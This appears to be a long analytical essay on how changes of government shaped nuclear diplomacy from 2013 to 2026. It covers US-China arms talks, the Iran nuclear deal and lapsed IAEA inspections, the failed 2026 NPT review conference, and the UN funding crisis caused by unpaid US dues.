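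China has long argued that the countries with the largest arsenals must make deep cuts first. CISAC's *Responding to Putin's Proposal to Extend New START* gives totals of about 3,700 warheads for the United States, 4,300 for Russia and 600 for China. Beijing has refused numerical limits under US presidents of both parties, so the main obstacle to such limits is probably Chinese policy rather than the outcome of US elections. Xi has been in power throughout, so nobody knows whether another Chinese leader would decide differently.

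A new American government can still change what it offers China in return for arms control talks. Biden sold arms to Taiwan, and the talks stopped. In May 2026 Trump said he was holding back an arms package for Taiwan worth at least $12 billion, and called it a good negotiating chip. His approach may make talks more likely, but Taiwan would bear much of the harm.

Lower-level contacts resumed in 2026. *WSJ*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report by the Russian radio station Govorit Moskva, describes meetings on the sidelines of gatherings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca. The meetings dealt with risk reduction and new verification methods, not an agreement to limit weapons. American officials also pressed China about a small nuclear test they say it carried out in June 2020, which China denies. The body that monitors nuclear tests detected two very small seismic events on the day of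 the alleged test but could not determine their cause from the data.

CNN reported in October that the two countries had discussed visits to each other's nuclear sites, and that China had proposed visits to weapons laboratories. Chinese officials denied making such a proposal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin held a summit in Shenzhen. In a declaration, they announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war. They set no timetable, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would have to comply with the declaration, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports.

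Daryl Kimball finds little new in this. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), he notes that the three countries made a stronger statement with Britain and France in 2022. The five have held a nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament.

Xi's statement left out the usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). This may be a shift, but Trump said that same morning that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons, which sounds like the same condition with a specific number. Russia does not seem eager for separate talks with Washington either. A month before the summit, its deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, saw no grounds for resuming them, according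 to Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026).

American politics could also limit what the dialogue produces. Trump went to Shenzhen just after his party lost control of Congress. Democrats had introduced resolutions early in 2026 calling for talks with both Russia and China, yet Chuck Schumer, their Senate leader, called the summit "a historic embarrassment". Any treaty would need some Democratic votes in the Senate. Trump could avoid a Senate vote by making a political commitment instead, but his successor could drop it just as easily.

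## Iran, the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Iran and the United States have each changed president several times since 2013, often during negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme. An Iranian president has less control over foreign policy than an American one, because the Supreme Leader, a senior cleric who serves for life, makes the final decisions. Ali Khamenei held that post from 1989 until an American and Israeli attack killed him on 28 February 2026.

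### The 2013 election and the 2015 deal

In June 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, a former nuclear negotiator who promised to end the country's isolation. Five months later Iran reached an interim agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. In July 2015 they concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, or JCPOA.

Rouhani's victory only partly explains the deal. American and Iranian officials had already met secretly in Oman in 2012, under his hard-line predecessor Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, and sanctions had cut Iran's oil exports by about half. The talks would probably have moved more slowly if Rouhani had lost. If Mitt Romney had beaten Barack Obama in 2012, there might have been no deal at all, because Romney wanted Iran to stop enriching uranium completely, which Khamenei refused to do.

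Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in a bomb. Centrifuges raise that share to between 3% and 5% for most power reactors and to about 90% for weapons. In return for relief from sanctions, Iran accepted limits with different end dates:

| What Iran accepted | Until |
|---|---|
| About 5,000 centrifuges enriching uranium, out of some 19,000 installed before the deal | January 2026 |
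| Enrichment to 3.67% at most, and a stock of 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas (about 203 kg of uranium) | January 2031 |
| No enrichment at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain | January 2031 |
| Monitoring of the production of centrifuge parts | 2036 |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 2041 |
| A promise never to seek nuclear weapons | No end date |

Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors access to places a state has not declared as nuclear sites. If Iran refused to admit them to a suspicious site, five of the eight members of a joint commission could require it to comply within 24 days. The Western members could therefore outvote Iran, Russia and China. The Obama administration estimated that Iran would need about a year to make enough uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months.

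Obama made the deal as a political commitment and could not have got it through the Senate as a treaty. In September 2015, 58 of the 100 senators voted to advance a resolution rejecting it, two short of the 60 needed. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke the deal "with the stroke of a pen".

Iran signed the deal anyway. This fits Buisseret and Bernhardt's model, in which two sides can still reach a deal despite the risk of a hostile successor government, if each side can stop delivering once the other stops. Iran would get money from oil sales while the deal lasted and could rebuild its stock of enriched uranium if the deal ended.

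The deal's protection against cheating was a UN procedure known as snapback. If a party complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto a resolution to keep them lifted, so Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning. The procedure was due to expire in October 2025.

### Why the United States left

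Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the JCPOA on 8 May 2018. He objected that its main limits would expire, leaving Iran free to build a large enrichment industry. The deal also did nothing about Iran's ballistic missiles or its support for armed groups in Lebanon, Syria and Yemen, which he said the sanctions relief was helping to pay for. Trump also thought the inspections were too weak, especially at military sites, and expected renewed sanctions to force Iran into a broader agreement.

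The deal's defenders answered that the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran within the main limits. They argued that the restrictions critics feared losing in 2031 would end in 2018 if the United States left. The negotiators had left out missiles and Iran's conduct in the region because including them would probably have meant no deal, and both would be more dangerous if Iran had a bomb. Defenders also noted that some inspections would outlast the limits, and that the United States could use the remaining years to negotiate an extension.

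The complaint about the deal's end dates was serious. Obama himself said in 2015 that by about the thirteenth year, the time Iran needed to produce material for a bomb might shrink almost to zero. This was a reason to start work on a successor agreement, but much less clearly a reason to leave the deal with more than twelve years of its main limits still to run.

Hillary Clinton supported the deal and would almost certainly have stayed in it. Several of Trump's Republican rivals in 2016 had promised to end it, so the change of party may have mattered more than Trump himself. Trump's choice of officials affected when he withdrew. He stayed in the deal for more than fifteen months while advisers such as Rex Tillerson, his secretary of state, urged him not to leave. He withdrew within weeks of replacing Tillerson and his national security adviser with opponents of the deal.

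Britain, France and Germany all changed leaders and ruling parties between 2015 and 2025. None left the nuclear deal, though they did little to make up for the trade Iran lost to American sanctions.

### Iran's enrichment after the exit

Iran kept to the stock limit for another year and then began to exceed it in July 2019, with Rouhani still president. The IAEA's quarterly estimates show what followed:

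| Date | Total enriched uranium (kg) | Of which enriched up to 60% (kg) | US president |
|---|---|---|---|
| JCPOA limit | 203 | 0 | |
| May 2019 | 174 | 0 | Trump |
| November 2020 | 2,443 | 0 | Trump |
| September 2021 | 2,441 | 10 | Biden |
| October 2024 | 6,604 | 182 | Biden |
| 13 June 2025 | 9,875 | 441 | Trump |

The total size of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile can be misleading. It fell by about 800 kg in the summer of 2021. Punja's *IAEA again highlights Iranian nuclear concerns* explains that Iran was feeding uranium enriched to 2% back into its centrifuges to make a smaller amount enriched to up to 5%, so the drop was not a concession.

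The level of enrichment matters more, because most of the enrichment work comes at the start. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. To reach 3.67%, a plant has to remove about 809 of the other atoms. It must remove 156 more to reach 20%, another 23 to reach 60%, and only 4 more to reach 90%. Real plants also lose some uranium-235 along the way. Iran's 441 kg at 60% contained about 265 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA counts 25 kg as roughly enough for one weapon, which is how it arrives at the ten weapons quoted in Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*.

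Inspections continued for almost three years after the American exit. In September 2020, according to Crisis Group, inspectors used the Additional Protocol to take samples at one of two suspect sites and had a date for visiting the other. Iran ended that access in February 2021, a month after Joe Biden took office, because of a law its parliament had passed the previous December.

Conservatives won control of Iran's parliament in February 2020, after the authorities barred many of their opponents from standing. They later passed a law requiring the government to enrich uranium to 20% and to restrict inspectors unless sanctions were lifted. The vote came days after the assassination of the country's leading nuclear scientist, which Iran blamed on Israel. President Rouhani's government opposed the law. The change in parliament thus helped push Iran further from the nuclear deal just after American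 voters had chosen a president who wanted to return to it.

### The failed attempt to restore the deal

The Biden and Rouhani governments began indirect talks in Vienna in April 2021. That month Iran started enriching uranium to 60%, after an explosion at its Natanz plant, which Iran blamed on Israel. On 18 June Ebrahim Raisi, a hardliner, won Iran's presidential election. Two days later the talks paused for more than five months.

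Meanwhile, inspectors were losing track of the programme. Iran had agreed to keep cameras running at some sites and store the recordings, but it refused access to a centrifuge workshop at Karaj. The Jerusalem Post reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, accused Iran of breaking a 12 September 2021 promise about the workshop. In June 2022, Iran removed 27 cameras after the IAEA's Board criticised it.

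Iran and the United States came close to agreement in March 2022 and again that August. Iran wanted Washington to stop listing its Revolutionary Guards as a terrorist organisation and the IAEA to end an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. Russia held up the talks in March by demanding that sanctions over Ukraine not affect its trade with Iran. By the autumn Iran was shooting protesters and supplying Russia with drones, and Biden had little political room left for a deal.

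Iran also asked for a guarantee that the next president would not leave the nuclear deal again. Biden could not give one because a political commitment would not bind his successor. Iran treated unreliability as a trait of the United States and not only of Trump, as most respondents did in Renshon and colleagues' experiments. But Khamenei also distinguished between leaders. *The Deadlock Surrounding Iran's Nuclear Program* (Shine, 2025) reports that by December 2025 he had ruled that the Trump administration was not a suitable partner.

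Raisi's election delayed the talks by months and probably hardened Iran's demands. But Khamenei supervised both negotiating teams, and the disputes over guarantees and sanctions had begun under Rouhani. A revived deal would have been more likely if Rouhani's faction had won in 2021, though Trump could still have ended it after he returned to office in 2025.

### From the strikes of 2025 to the war of 2026

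In July 2024, after Raisi died in a helicopter crash, Iranians elected Masoud Pezeshkian, who favoured talks with the West. Four months later Americans elected Trump again. The two governments held five rounds of talks in the spring of 2025, but Trump demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, and it refused.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing for years to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared locations. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Israel argued that Iran would soon be able to build a bomb and that waiting was too dangerous. US intelligence agencies had said in March that they did not believe Iran was building one.

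Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA on 2 July, and two attempts to restart inspections followed. In September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures in Cairo, but Britain, France and Germany had already begun the snapback process, citing Iran's breaches of the 2015 deal. UN sanctions returned on 28 September. Pezeshkian said Iran would not leave the NPT in response, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (2025). On 20 November, the IAEA Board demanded fuller reporting on Iran's uranium, and Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement the same day.

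The other attempt was a new round of American–Iranian talks in Geneva in February 2026, which Grossi attended as an adviser. The two sides met on 26 February, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran two days later. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* argues that Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy, lacked technical knowledge and misdescribed Iran's positions, which probably helped convince Trump that Iran was not serious. If so, his appointment may have mattered almost as much as Trump's election. The association bases this on Witkoff's briefings and on descriptions of Iran's last proposal, as it had not seen the proposal itself.

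Mojtaba Khamenei succeeded his father. In June 2026 he allowed Pezeshkian to sign a memorandum with Trump to end the war, although he said he had a "different view" of what it should include. The text, in Iran Watch's *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), repeats Iran's promise not to develop nuclear weapons. Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision, and a final deal, due within 60 days, would settle the future of enrichment. The memorandum sets no date for inspectors to return and does not mention missiles.

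*Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) reports that Trump also told the New York Times he could accept a 15-year halt to enrichment. A halt would be stricter than the JCPOA's limits but, like them, would expire. After eight years of sanctions and two military campaigns, Trump was considering a deal with two of the features that had led him to leave the JCPOA.

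The ceasefire broke down within about two weeks. The United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on ships and struck back, while Iran accuses the United States of breaking the memorandum. Davenport (2026), in *Trump Threatens Economic Warfare on Iran*, finds that both sides violated it. The 60-day period ended in August with little discussion of nuclear issues.

### What inspectors no longer know

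Inspectors measure nuclear material, seal the containers and install cameras so that they can check on later visits whether anyone has moved it. The IAEA calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". If the record is interrupted, inspectors have to find and measure everything again, and they may never learn what happened during the gap.

Before the bombing, the IAEA knew a lot about Iran's declared uranium. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) states that inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kg enriched to 60%. Since the bombing, the agency has been unable to say how much enriched uranium Iran has, what form it is in or where it is. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but by November 2026 they had not done so for seventeen months.

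The IAEA believes that much of Iran's uranium enriched to 60% is in tunnels at Isfahan. Satellite images taken before the 2026 war showed regular traffic at the entrance, but not what the vehicles carried. The enrichment plant that Iran declared in June 2025 may be in the same tunnels. The agency does not know the plant's exact location or whether it holds any uranium, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

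IAEA inspectors had lost track of Iran's centrifuges long before the strikes. Since February 2021, they have had no access to the workshops where Iran makes and assembles them. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that Iran might have moved thousands of centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz that the IAEA has never inspected. Iran denies that any nuclear activity takes place there.

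These gaps are more serious in combination. By a rough calculation, a single group of 174 advanced centrifuges could enrich enough 60% uranium to weapons grade for one bomb in about a month. Iran would still have to build a working weapon. Davenport saw no concerted effort to rebuild the programme as of September 2026, but inspectors cannot confirm this.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, so Iran can no longer produce 60% uranium at anything like its earlier rate. But they also ended IAEA checks on the uranium it had already made. Whether Iran is further from a bomb than it was on 12 June 2025 depends largely on what happened to those 441 kg.

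### Iran's reasons and the referral to the Security Council

Iran's ambassador to the IAEA argued to the agency's Board in September 2026 that international law excuses a state from a duty that unforeseen events have made impossible to fulfil (Najafi, 2026, *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*). He said that no country could open its nuclear sites while under attack, and that the IAEA itself had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety. He added that the agency had never reported the diversion of even a gram of Iranian material.

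Iran also fears that information given to inspectors could help its enemies choose targets. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that in November Iran cited Trump's threats against its nuclear facilities and an American reward of up to $20 million for information about the programme.

The IAEA replies that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Iran's safety argument is persuasive for visits to a damaged tunnel during a war, but not for everything Iran has withheld. The IAEA offered to examine the design of the Isfahan plant at an office in Tehran, but Iran did not agree. Iran also has not sent the required written report on its uranium. Thirteen declared facilities escaped damage in June 2025, yet in the year to November 2026 Iran let inspectors into few places other than the Bushehr power station,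 which uses Russian fuel. Because inspectors cannot look for diversion, the lack of any reported case is weak evidence that none has occurred.

The Board's rules require it to report a breach to the Security Council, but after finding Iran in breach it put this off at five meetings, from June 2025 to June 2026. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) presents the delay as a series of chances that Iran did not take. On 9 September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the Council for the first time in 20 years. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives the vote as 23 in favour and three against, with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted no, and either can veto any new sanctions.

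The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024) records that the Board voted to censure Iran in 2024, when Biden was president, with 20 members in favour, two against and 12 abstaining. The Board's membership changes from year to year, so small differences between votes mean little. But the United States backed pressure on Iran at the IAEA under both presidents, while Russia and China opposed it, so these divisions have depended very little on who was president.

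When the Board met again in November, inspectors had still not seen the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador replied that the accusation reversed cause and effect and blamed the victim, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

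### Whether other leaders would have acted differently

If Clinton had won in 2016 and the deal had survived, its limits on enrichment and stockpiles would still have applied in June 2025. Iran would have had at most about 203 kg of enriched uranium, none of it enriched above 3.67%, and far less reason to restrict inspectors. Israel might have attacked anyway, but its argument that time had run out would have been much weaker. The 2016 election therefore had a larger effect than any other election in this history. A later president could still have left the deal, and by 2026 the limits on centrifuge numbers would have been expiring.

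The American exit from the nuclear deal did not force Iran to enrich uranium to 60%. Iran could have kept responding to American sanctions with small, reversible steps, as it did in 2019. No other NPT member without nuclear weapons has produced uranium enriched to that level. Iran has also failed to explain uranium traces found at undeclared sites, which would have troubled the IAEA under any American president. The traces may come from a weapons programme that Western officials believe Iran ran until 2003.

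The 2024 US election probably affected the strikes. In October 2024 Biden said publicly that he would not support an Israeli attack on Iran's nuclear sites. Kamala Harris might have taken the same position, though by June 2025 Iran had more than twice as much uranium enriched to 60%. Israel could have struck without American help, but only the United States had bombs heavy enough for a plant as deep as Fordow.

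Benjamin Netanyahu ordered Israel's 2025 attack on Iran, but a different Israeli leader might not have been more cautious. The main opposition leaders supported the attack. *War returns to Iran with Israel, US strikes* (Dawn, 2026) reports that Naftali Bennett, a former prime minister and rival of Netanyahu, said in June 2026 that the countdown to regime change in Iran would begin once Israel had a new government.

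The killing of Iran's Supreme Leader has not produced a government more open to inspectors. His son and successor, Mojtaba Khamenei, came from the same ruling circle, and the statistical studies give reason to expect little change from such a succession. But the war makes this a poor test, because almost any Iranian leader would have had reason to keep the uranium's location secret.

### Three review conferences without agreement

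The dispute over Iran also dominated the NPT's review conference in New York in April and May 2026. After four weeks, diplomats had cut the draft from thirteen pages to eight, with one paragraph still bracketed as disputed. That paragraph expressed concern about unresolved breaches of safeguards and added that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities.

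The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, chose not to put the text to the meeting, which would have made one side block it in public. He said that no single state had blocked consensus. The American delegate accused Iran of holding the treaty's members hostage. Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) quotes the association's director, Daryl Kimball, as saying that Trump's exit from the JCPOA had complicated the dispute.

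Different governments caused the two earlier failures:

| Conference | Main cause of failure | Who governed |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | The United States rejected a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction | Obama, in his seventh year |
| 2022 | Russia rejected references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied at Zaporizhzhia | Putin, in power for over two decades |
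| 2026 | The United States and Iran could not agree on wording about Iran | Trump in the United States; Mojtaba Khamenei in Iran |

Obama's government joined a consensus at the 2010 NPT review conference and blocked one in 2015, so a change of president does not explain the difference. Russia blocked consensus in 2022 after invading Ukraine, also without a change of leader. The dispute at the 2026 conference grew partly out of American elections, but other disagreements might have prevented a consensus anyway. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) points to disputes over North Korea and Zaporizhzhia.

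Some of the disagreement followed American politics. Trump's delegates tried to remove from the text support for the nuclear test ban treaty, which Biden's government had endorsed, and most other states resisted. But the five nuclear-weapon states, despite having very different governments in 2026, worked together to weaken the passages on disarmament. None of them wanted a text that committed it to negotiate urgently.

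NPT review conferences can succeed even when relations between states are hostile. The 1985 conference reached consensus while Ronald Reagan was president and nuclear arsenals were close to their Cold War peak. Four years earlier, Israel had bombed a reactor in Iraq that was under IAEA safeguards. Chatham House attributes the consensus to the superpowers' decision to keep their other disputes separate from the treaty.

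Experts disagree about how much harm three failed review conferences do. NTI's *Three Strikes* (2026) compares the conferences to annual climate summits, which keep states talking even when the results are weak. Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026) replies that treaties also need political authority, and that pretending the failures don't matter is self-soothing. A final document would not have returned inspectors to Isfahan. The greater danger is that a state without nuclear weapons concludes from Iran's experience that the treaty no longer protects it. Iran declared its facilities and admitted inspectors, and two nuclear-armed states bombed it. But Iran also broke its safeguards agreement and enriched uranium to a level with little civilian use, so other governments could conclude instead that the treaty still protects states that comply.

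## The United Nations after the US change of government in 2025

The United States left the Iran deal but is still a member of the UN and the IAEA. Even so, the second Trump administration has weakened the UN by not paying US dues.

### What the United States owes

The General Assembly sets each member's share of UN costs every three years, mainly according to national income. The US share of the regular budget, which pays for the Secretariat, the Assembly and the Security Council, is 22%, the most the rules allow. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Much Does the U.S. Fund the United Nations?* puts the US share at about $760 million in 2026, out of roughly $3.45 billion. The US share of the separate peacekeeping budget is about 26%.

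Some of the US debt to the UN is older than the administration that took office in 2025. In 1994 Congress capped US payments at 25% of total peacekeeping costs, less than the share the UN charges the United States. Congress often waived the cap until 2017. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that the cap alone had left the United States more than a billion dollars behind on its payments before 2025.

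The change of government mainly affected the UN's regular budget. Members together owed $760 million on it at the end of 2024, according to Global Issues' *UN chief warns unpaid dues near $1.6 billion, as budget cuts deepen* (2025). The United States paid nothing towards it in 2025. But it agreed to pay $682 million for peacekeeping, about half of that year's bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Agrees to Pay Some But Not All* (2025).

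By 30 April 2026 the United States owed $2.04 billion on the regular budget and $2.25 billion on peacekeeping, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026). In September it paid $725 million of its regular budget debt, nearly a full year's dues, and $102 million of its peacekeeping debt. But a new peacekeeping year had brought new bills in July, and the total owed at the end of September was $4.26 billion, almost the same as in April, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026). The US government says it owes much less than the UN claims.

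The United States could soon lose its vote in the General Assembly. Eugene Chen, a former UN official, said in August that this would probably happen in January 2027 unless the United States paid more than the planned $725 million, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*. Schaefer (2026) testified to Congress that US dues were about $2.2 billion a year. Two years' dues would be about $4.4 billion, only slightly more than the United States owed in September. UN officials said that month that another $1.1 billion might arrive soon.

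### How the UN cut its spending

The UN first borrowed from its own funds. Jose Navarro, a financial controller, lists the loans in *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026): $250 million from a reserve fund to cover the September 2025 payroll, then $227 million from a special account, then $130 million left over from closed tribunals. Even so, the UN nearly ran out of cash in December 2025.

Secretary-General António Guterres proposed cutting the 2026 budget by 15%. The General Assembly cut it by about 7% and abolished some 2,900 posts, though the Congressional Research Service counts just over 1,000 departures. In October 2025, Guterres also told peacekeeping missions to spend 15% less and send home a quarter of their troops and police.

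An old accounting rule made the shortage worse. If the UN spent less than its budget, it had to credit the difference to its members, even when it had underspent only because some of them had not paid. Under this rule, it would have had to credit them about $420 million in January 2027. In June 2026 the Assembly changed the rule for a four-year trial, so that the UN returns only money it actually has. Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026) quotes the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, comparing the change to getting a damaged boat to the coast for repair.

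The UN has had cash shortages since at least 2019, and many members pay late. But UN officials attribute around 95% of overdue regular-budget dues to the United States. A Harris administration would almost certainly have paid those dues, as the Biden administration did, so most of the emergency since 2025 probably results from the 2024 election. It would still have faced the cap on US peacekeeping contributions.

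Trump's return only partly explains the change, because Congress refused the deep cuts his first administration proposed. In July 2025, by contrast, Congress cancelled money it had already approved. Republicans controlled both houses in the first two years of each term, but by 2025 they had become more willing to go along with the president.

### The IAEA's separate budget

The IAEA collects its own dues, so the UN's cash crisis does not directly reduce the money for nuclear inspections. The United States pays about a quarter of those dues. The Trump administration has kept the country in the agency and used the US seat on its Board of Governors to press Iran.

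The American contribution to the IAEA is still at some risk. US dues to the agency come from the same State Department account as dues to the UN, and Trump's budget request for 2027 would cut that account by 79%, to $292 million. This is less than half of what US dues to the UN regular budget alone would require. If Congress agreed, the administration would have to choose which organisations to pay, and it might well put the IAEA near the top of the list.

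### The order to leave 66 bodies

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered US agencies to stop taking part in or funding 66 international bodies, 31 of them connected to the UN. They include the UN climate convention, UN Women, the UN's trade and development body (UNCTAD) and its Peacebuilding Fund. Pulver's *Trump withdraws US from 66 international organizations and treaties* also lists groups concerned with piracy, oceans and counterterrorism. The White House's *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* does not list the IAEA, and the United States kept its seat on the Security Council.

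The administration says it wants the UN to return to its core task of keeping peace. Secretary of State Marco Rubio described the wider system as "often dominated by progressive ideology and detached from national interests", in a statement quoted by the student newspaper Manual RedEye. The administration left the Human Rights Council and the World Health Organization (WHO) separately, accusing the council of bias against Israel and the WHO of demanding unfairly large payments.

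Many of the 66 are not formal organisations. The UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, for example, is an office inside the Secretariat. The United States cannot resign from it, and still owes its share of the budget that pays for it. Leaving such a body means that American officials stop attending and voluntary funding ends. A later president could reverse much of this by instructing the State Department.

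### How long earlier losses lasted

Later governments have reversed several earlier American exits and funding cuts, though some took much longer than others:

| What the United States did | Who reversed it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Gave notice of leaving the WHO, July 2020 | Biden, January 2021 | Six months, and the exit never took effect |
| Left UNESCO, end of 1984 | George W. Bush, 2003 | Almost 19 years |
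| Stopped funding UNESCO, 2011 | Biden, 2023 | About 12 years |
| Left UNESCO, end of 2018 | Biden, 2023 | About four and a half years |
| Limited its use of peacekeeping credits, 2017 | Biden, 2021 | About four years |
| Left the WHO, January 2026 | Nobody so far | |

The two WHO cases differ mainly in their timing. In 2020 Trump gave the required year's notice with only six months of his term left. In 2025 he ordered the withdrawal on his first day back in office, so it took effect with three years of his term left.

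The 2011 freeze happened under Barack Obama, with no change of government, after UNESCO admitted the Palestinian territories as a full member. The United States and Israel had opposed the admission.

Funding can take longer to restore than membership. The United States had used peacekeeping credits, which are unspent funds from past missions, to cover the part of its dues above the congressional cap. The Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* records that Biden restored this practice in early 2021, but the debt had already built up. Ronald Reagan withheld dues in the 1980s to force administrative reforms and eventually released the money. According to an older Congressional Research Service guide, his decision started the US practice of paying some dues up to a year late, which no president since has ended.

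### Whether China filled the gap

China has not replaced the missing money. The United States contributed more than $14 billion across the UN system in 2024, and China contributed $2.5 billion. Most of the American total was voluntary, and other members have no obligation to replace it. Schaefer notes that the United States supplied over half of all government contributions to the UN's refugee agency that year.

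China's share of the regular budget has risen to 20%, close to the American share, because its economy has grown. It pays in full but late. In 2025 it paid on 29 October. In April 2026 it owed $429 million, and it was still not on the list of fully paid members in mid-August, two weeks before Ramanathan expected the UN to run out of cash. It had paid by September. The title of Human Rights Watch's *UN Takes Key Step to Ease Financial Crisis Fueled by US, China* (2026) attributes the crisis to both countries, but China's late payments do not involve a change of government.

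China's influence at the UN is harder to measure. China provides more peacekeepers than any other permanent member of the Security Council. In December 2025 it spoke for a group of countries that want UN reform to put development first, while the United States wants to shrink or close programmes. With fewer American officials present, China may win more of these arguments. But its activity at the UN was growing well before 2025, and warnings of a Chinese takeover are mostly predictions so far.

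### The contest to succeed Guterres

Guterres's second term ends on 31 December 2026, and the UN has not chosen a successor. The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General, but only on the recommendation of the Security Council. A candidate needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member.

The Council tests support in secret straw polls, where each member marks every candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". In later rounds, the permanent members' ballots are a different colour, which reveals how many potential vetoes a candidate faces but not whose they are. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) gives leading results from the tenth poll, on 30 November:

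| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members among those discouraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan, Costa Rica | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh, United Arab Emirates | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett, Guyana | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi, Argentina | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Grynspan would win easily if no state had a veto. Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 3rd straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026) reports that she had ten votes in the first poll, on 30 July, so her position has hardly changed in four months of voting.

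Two permanent members discouraged each of Grynspan, Rodrigues-Birkett and Grossi, so at least one government other than the United States opposed each of them. This includes Grynspan, even though she heads UNCTAD, one of the bodies on Trump's list. Only one permanent member discouraged Nusseibeh, and nobody outside the Council knows which. If that government switched to supporting her, she would have exactly nine votes and no veto.

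American vetoes in the selection of the Secretary-General also predate Trump's presidency. In 1996, Bill Clinton's administration vetoed a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali, whom all fourteen other Security Council members supported. This time, the US ambassador, Mike Waltz, has publicly pushed for a decision. Massoud (2026), in *UN Security Council's ninth straw poll brings no resolution*, reports that he called for candidates without enough support to step aside.

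If the Security Council misses the deadline for recommending a new secretary-general, a senior UN official may have to act as caretaker. Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group told the Associated Press that the possibility of a vacancy was becoming more credible by the day. A caretaker could keep the UN's offices running but would have little authority to mediate between nuclear powers or negotiate with the United States, the UN's largest debtor.

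### Pressure for reform and the damage it does

Critics of the UN argue that it changes only when its main funder stops paying. Schaefer points out that the UN charges the United States more than 184 other countries combined, yet gives it one vote in the General Assembly, the same as a country paying less than $40,000. There is a precedent from the late 1990s, when Congress held back about $1 billion. A 1999 law sponsored by Senators Jesse Helms and Joe Biden promised the money in return for specific reforms. The UN agreed, and the US share of the regular budget fell from 25% to 22%.

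In April 2026 the administration reportedly offered to pay a "significant" part of its debt if the UN changed its pensions and removed more senior posts. The US mission to the UN says the 2026 budget has already saved the United States $570 million. One member can't have saved that much, because a 7% cut takes only about $260 million off the whole budget, and the American share of this would be less than $60 million.

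Some cuts would probably have happened anyway. Guterres launched his reform programme in March 2025, and the UN goes through a round of reform every five to ten years. American pressure almost certainly made the cuts larger and faster, but whether it made the UN more efficient is less clear. Navarro argues that hiring freezes and postponed programmes are symptoms of insolvency. The State Department is also badly placed to judge the results, since its inspector general found in January 2026 that the responsible bureau had struggled to find ways to measure UN reform.

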